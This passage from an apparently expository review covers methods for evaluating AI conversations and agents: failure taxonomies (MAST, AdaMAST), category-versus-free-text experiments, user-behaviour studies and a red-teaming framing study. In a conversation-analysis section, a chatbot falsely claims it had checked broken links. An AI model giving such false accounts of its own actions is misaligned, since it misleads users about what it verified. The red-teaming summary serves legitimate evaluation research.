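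| 14 scripted scenarios | A clinical psychologist | Scripts and settings, with detailed scores on request | The researchers abandoned their expectation about empathy |

The audits with the best evidence about real use are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the conversations are private. Publishing the prompts, as Sharma and colleagues did, lets another company apply the same definitions to its own logs. Without shared definitions, readers can't compare OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance with Anthropic's for vulnerability to learn which chatbot has more users at risk.

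In August 2026, McBain and colleagues proposed a common taxonomy for conversations about mental health, epocrates reports. It would separate crises, requests for clinical help, and general emotional or personal use. For crises, auditors would check whether the chatbot detects the danger and directs the user to help. For clinical requests, they would check accuracy and referrals. For general use, they would look at dependence and suitability for the user's age.

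## Does sorting reveal more than open-ended judgement?

An evaluator can apply a list reliably without learning anything a careful reader would have missed. To test whether a list helps, researchers could give two groups of evaluators the same conversations and time, give only one group the list, and compare what each group notices. Such trials are hard to find. Finch and colleagues' comparison of behaviour labels with ratings comes fairly close, but an annotator who gives a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't describe what went wrong.

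The closest comparisons of categories with free text come from research on AI agents. Agents leave long records of their actions, and a test can often show whether they completed the task. Researchers can therefore check whether agents complete more tasks when feedback is given as categories than when it is given as free text.

### MAST, a fixed list of 14 failures

MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers systems in which several language models work together. Its creators drew it from hundreds of annotated records and published it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). The 14 failures fall into three groups:

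| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | The system stops too early or approves a wrong result |

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that in the original validation, a language model's labels matched experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The categories also separate failed runs from successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), "incorrect verification" appeared in 66% of one model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The definition explains part of that gap, since the category applies only when an agent approves an erroneous result.

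A fixed list also fits some systems badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep information private. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST. Because the agents don't share a single process, three MAST failures, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise.

### AdaMAST, a list for each system

Some of MAST's creators responded with AdaMAST, a method that builds a separate list from each system's own records. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, describe four stages:

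1. A language model reads a sample of records to identify the subject matter, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour, such as getting stuck in a loop.
2. It proposes categories for faults in the overall system, faults in a particular role and faults in handling the subject.
3. It removes duplicates and categories without evidence, and looks for gaps.
4. Four language models test whether they can apply the draft consistently.

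Each of the three kinds of fault has a different repair, so a developer might change the software that coordinates the agents, redefine one agent's job, or supply missing knowledge. For a system that solved graduate-level mathematics problems, the most common category was "premature reasoning truncation", which means stopping partway through a derivation and giving an intermediate figure as the answer. Across 203 lists that the method produced, the median length was 20 categories.

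The fourth stage is an agreement gate, which a list must pass before anyone uses it. In each round, the four models look for errors in five new records and keep the errors that at least two of them found. They then assign each error to one of the three broad kinds and to a specific category, and discuss disagreements. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 for the broad kinds and coverage is at least 70%. Otherwise the program merges, adds or redefines categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

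Cemri and colleagues state that the gate shows a list is "consistently applicable" but doesn't certify that its categories are correct. The evidence of consistency is also limited, because the models settle which errors to label before classifying them, they share notes from earlier rounds, and the required kappa doesn't apply to the specific categories.

#### Agreement with experts

To test correctness, the researchers used TRAIL, a collection of 117 agent records that four software engineers had labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of four language models labelled the records with that list and with one from AdaMAST. The panel's agreement with the engineers (kappa) was 0.682 with AdaMAST's list and 0.516 with the hand-made list, even though the engineers had used the hand-made one.

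However, both figures are for the three broad areas of reasoning, planning and system errors. On TRAIL's 20 specific categories, the AdaMAST panel's kappa was only about 0.34, even though the panel could discuss its labels. The 0.682 was also calculated by treating an area as present if any one of the four models reported it. When the researchers required two models to report it, kappa fell to 0.500, and with three, to 0.307. AdaMAST's categories seem to help models find the general area of a problem, but the test provides much less support for their specific diagnoses.

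The researchers also compared lists from six domains, including competitive programming and a simulated marketplace. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.14. Two lists of 20 categories with that overlap would share about five. When the researchers reduced the lists to general families of failure, such as loops and wrong formats, overlap rose to 0.50.

Cemri and colleagues take the low figure of 0.14 as evidence that no fixed list would be enough. I think it only partly supports that conclusion, because a language model might also produce rather different lists from two samples of the same system's records. The overlap between those lists would be the natural baseline for comparison.

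### Categories compared with free text

The most direct comparison tested four versions of an AI agent on 50 software repair tasks. In three versions, the agent paused three times during each task to review its work. One wrote a free-text critique, one checked for the failures in MAST, and one checked for those in a list from AdaMAST. The fourth version did no reviews. The researchers ran this experiment with an agent program called SWE-agent, then ran a similar one in Claude Code without the free-text version.

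| Type of review | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (25 tasks) | 64.0% |
| Free text | 60% (30 tasks) | not tested |
| MAST | 68% (34 tasks) | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST | 70% (35 tasks) | 70.7% |

In SWE-agent, AdaMAST led the fixed list by one task and free text by five. Either lead could be due to chance. Even if the agent had solved every task with AdaMAST that it solved with free text, plus five more, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06. The p-value would be higher if each version solved some tasks that the other missed.

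A larger experiment used 133 questions about documents. The agent reviewed its work in both versions but had AdaMAST's categories in only one. It answered 69 questions correctly with the categories and 59 without them (p ≈ 0.10). Results were better with the categories in both experiments, but neither experiment is conclusive.

Cemri and colleagues also used the feedback to redesign systems of agents. A program repeatedly rewrote a system after receiving either categories with supporting quotations or free-text reflections on what had gone wrong. The categories led to better final systems on all five sets of problems. On the largest set, 655 mathematics problems, the final system scored 91.9% with AdaMAST, 89.5% with MAST and 87.9% with free text. With that many problems, the scores are fairly precise, but each final system came from a single run of the program, and another run might have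 produced a different system. On a smaller set of 30 problems, the researchers repeated the run four times, and AdaMAST did better than free text each time, by an average of five percentage points.

#### The same evidence in different forms

In these experiments, the categories and the free text could contain different information. To test the effect of format alone, the researchers presented one model's analysis of failed runs as categories, as a prose summary or as excerpts from the records. Over three searches for each format, the final systems averaged 56.7% with categories, 61.1% with prose and 56.7% with excerpts. These differences were within the normal variation between searches.

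There is no clear evidence that putting a diagnosis into categories makes it more useful than the same diagnosis in prose. Cemri and colleagues accept this and make the more modest claim that the benefit comes from building a vocabulary once and reusing it. This matters to an evaluator with 1,000 critiques, who can't count how often a fault occurs until someone has decided which critiques describe the same fault.

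The exact list also didn't always matter. In another test, a program had to pick the best of an agent's five attempts at each task. With one agent, MAST and AdaMAST both came close to the best possible result, and in one variant MAST was slightly ahead. With all three agents, a list built for olympiad mathematics did at least as well as the list built for the actual tasks. The three-part structure scored 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points higher than a flat list on two sets of problems, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

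#### Checklists compared with overall verdicts

Trials that compare detailed criteria with an overall grade are also scarce. One experiment by Cemri and colleagues comes close. Two language models predicted whether an agent's answer to a mathematics problem was right. Having AdaMAST's list available made little difference, with the smaller model scoring 0.900 without it and between 0.900 and 0.925 with it. (The score averages accuracy on successful and failed runs.)

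The models' scores fell by 0.13 to 0.24 when the researchers made them check each category on the list before deciding. The models found real faults in runs that had still reached the right answer, and predicted that those runs had failed. They could still rank the runs well, so the checklist contained useful information, but they took too many small faults as signs of failure. An evaluator who fails a conversation for any fault on a list could make the same mistake.

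All this evidence comes from agents doing tasks whose results can be checked, and most of it is about categories that helped a system correct itself. Ordinary conversations can rarely be checked this way. In the bridge conversation, for example, no test fails when the assistant says 1936.

### Predicting what users can do alone

Researchers can also test categories for human-AI conversations by checking whether they predict a later measurement. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) labelled how people talked to an assistant during a game, then measured how well they played without it. The labels describe what users do, so they are closer to a situation set than to a failure taxonomy.

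Participants played the end of a Connect Four or Othello game with help from GPT-5.5, then played similar positions alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that its mistakes wouldn't distort the comparison. The assistant could reveal the move if asked.

The first study had 139 participants and used Connect Four. Two behaviours best separated the stronger unassisted players from the weaker ones: thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three") and asking for the solution ("What should I do now?"). The researchers then tested only those two in Othello, with 111 people who had the assistant and 100 who didn't.

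Three language models labelled each message by majority vote. On a blind sample of 150 messages, their agreement with a human coder (kappa) was 0.94 for requests for the solution and 0.62 for thinking aloud. The table shows how the share of a participant's messages with each label correlated with their Othello scores.

| Behaviour | Score with the assistant | Later score without it |
|---|---|---|
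| Thinking aloud | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

The correlations with later play are modest. Squaring them suggests that thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in participants' ranking, and asking for the solution accounts for about 5%. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished their unassisted games with 1.78 more discs, on a board of 64 squares, than people who never had the assistant.

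An evaluator who judged the conversations by the score at the time would have preferred the ones in which people just asked for the move, but those people tended to play worse later. Users' opinions could also be misleading. One participant called the assistant unhelpful and lost the assisted game badly, but then tied for the best unassisted score.

The study doesn't show that thinking aloud makes people better players, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to do it. People who study the board carefully may be more likely both to explain their moves and to learn from the game. The result held after Li and colleagues adjusted for participants' first unaided move, their confidence in it and their self-rated skill. But those measures barely predicted performance even among people without the assistant, so adjusting for them does little to rule out this explanation.

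The researchers did establish a narrower effect. When they rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move, the assistant was more likely to give the move. This shows that phrasing affects the assistant's next reply, but not whether it affects later play. The study compared the labels with game scores but not with a reader's general impression of each conversation, so the labels may predict scores no better than a careful reader would.

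In the transcripts, the label "thinking aloud" covered quite different behaviour. One participant explained that a move would gain the most pieces, which let the assistant correct a misunderstanding about diagonals. Another talked about planning the next three turns and questioned whether the assistant was certain, but said little about the board. When a message with this label proposed a square and asked whether it was good, the odds that the assistant would then name the best move were 6.7 times as high as after other thinking aloud. The odds were about a quarter as high for messages that asked why something had happened. These subtypes didn't predict later play, though most people wrote too few such messages for a good test.

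### What close reading finds

Conversation analysis is a more systematic form of open-ended reading. The analyst examines how each turn responds to the one before it and how it can change what earlier turns seem to mean. In a master's thesis from Nijmegen, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) applied this method to WildChat conversations in which users noticed a chatbot's error and pursued it over several turns. Erdal found 24 such conversations and analysed six in detail.

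The thesis takes its title from a conversation in which the chatbot gave the user three broken links to a laptop maker's website. When the user complained, the chatbot said the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Someone counting wrong information could record the three links but overlook this false explanation. That explanation might leave the user thinking the chatbot had verified the links.

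A false explanation can also change how a user understands the original error. Another user, after several bad links, asked whether the chatbot had made up fake websites. It said it had and apologised for misleading the user, who replied "Dick move dude". The bad links now looked like deliberate deception rather than incompetence. This case is unusual because the user had first told the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them, but the change can only be seen by reading the turns in order.

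The same request can also have different purposes. One user found a passage by the ancient Greek writer Pausanias online, told the chatbot that its quotation wasn't there, and then asked it for the full text. This would probably count as retrieval on Shelby and colleagues' list of request types, but Erdal interprets it as a test of whether the chatbot knew the text. The chatbot produced a longer version of the false quotation, and the user left.

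A user may thank a chatbot even after working hard to correct it. One user who wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case corrected the chatbot twice, then pasted in 175 words of accurate information. When an old mistake came back, the user asked for a version that didn't mention the family, then thanked the chatbot for the result. An annotator who inferred satisfaction from the thanks would miss the repeated errors, and one who searched for complaints would miss the correction phrased as an ordinary request.

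An evaluator could turn some of these findings into categories. For instance, they could add "false explanation of its own error" to a failure taxonomy, and annotators could then count it in thousands of conversations. But the count would not show how one false explanation led a particular user to suspect deception.

The 24 cases can't show how common any of this is. Erdal searched English conversations of at least six turns for words such as "wrong" and for repeated chatbot apologies, so the cases include only errors that users noticed and challenged. The chatbots were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and current systems that can search the web probably produce fewer broken links. Erdal also couldn't ask users what they had meant. But the thesis prints long excerpts, so readers can dispute an interpretation, which is difficult with a table of counts.

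### Guided and unguided red-teaming

Evaluators planning red-teaming face a similar choice between telling testers which harm to look for and letting them decide. STAR assigned targets to its testers but couldn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied the red-teaming instructions and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They first reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, then adapted instructions from five real ones to three kinds of harm. Each harm had three levels of detail: a broad area, a narrower area, or one specific example within it. This gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model used each set to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried each attack on five other models, making 22,500 attempts in total.

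Attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and the most specific instructions than with those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The result for definitions is fairly weak evidence against giving testers a detailed taxonomy. The definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways that could explain the lower success rate.

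Even the broadest instructions in the experiment named an area of harm, so it didn't compare guided with unguided testing. The attackers were language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, but their main measure was how often attacks succeeded. Testers who concentrate on one weakness could succeed often while finding only one kind of failure.
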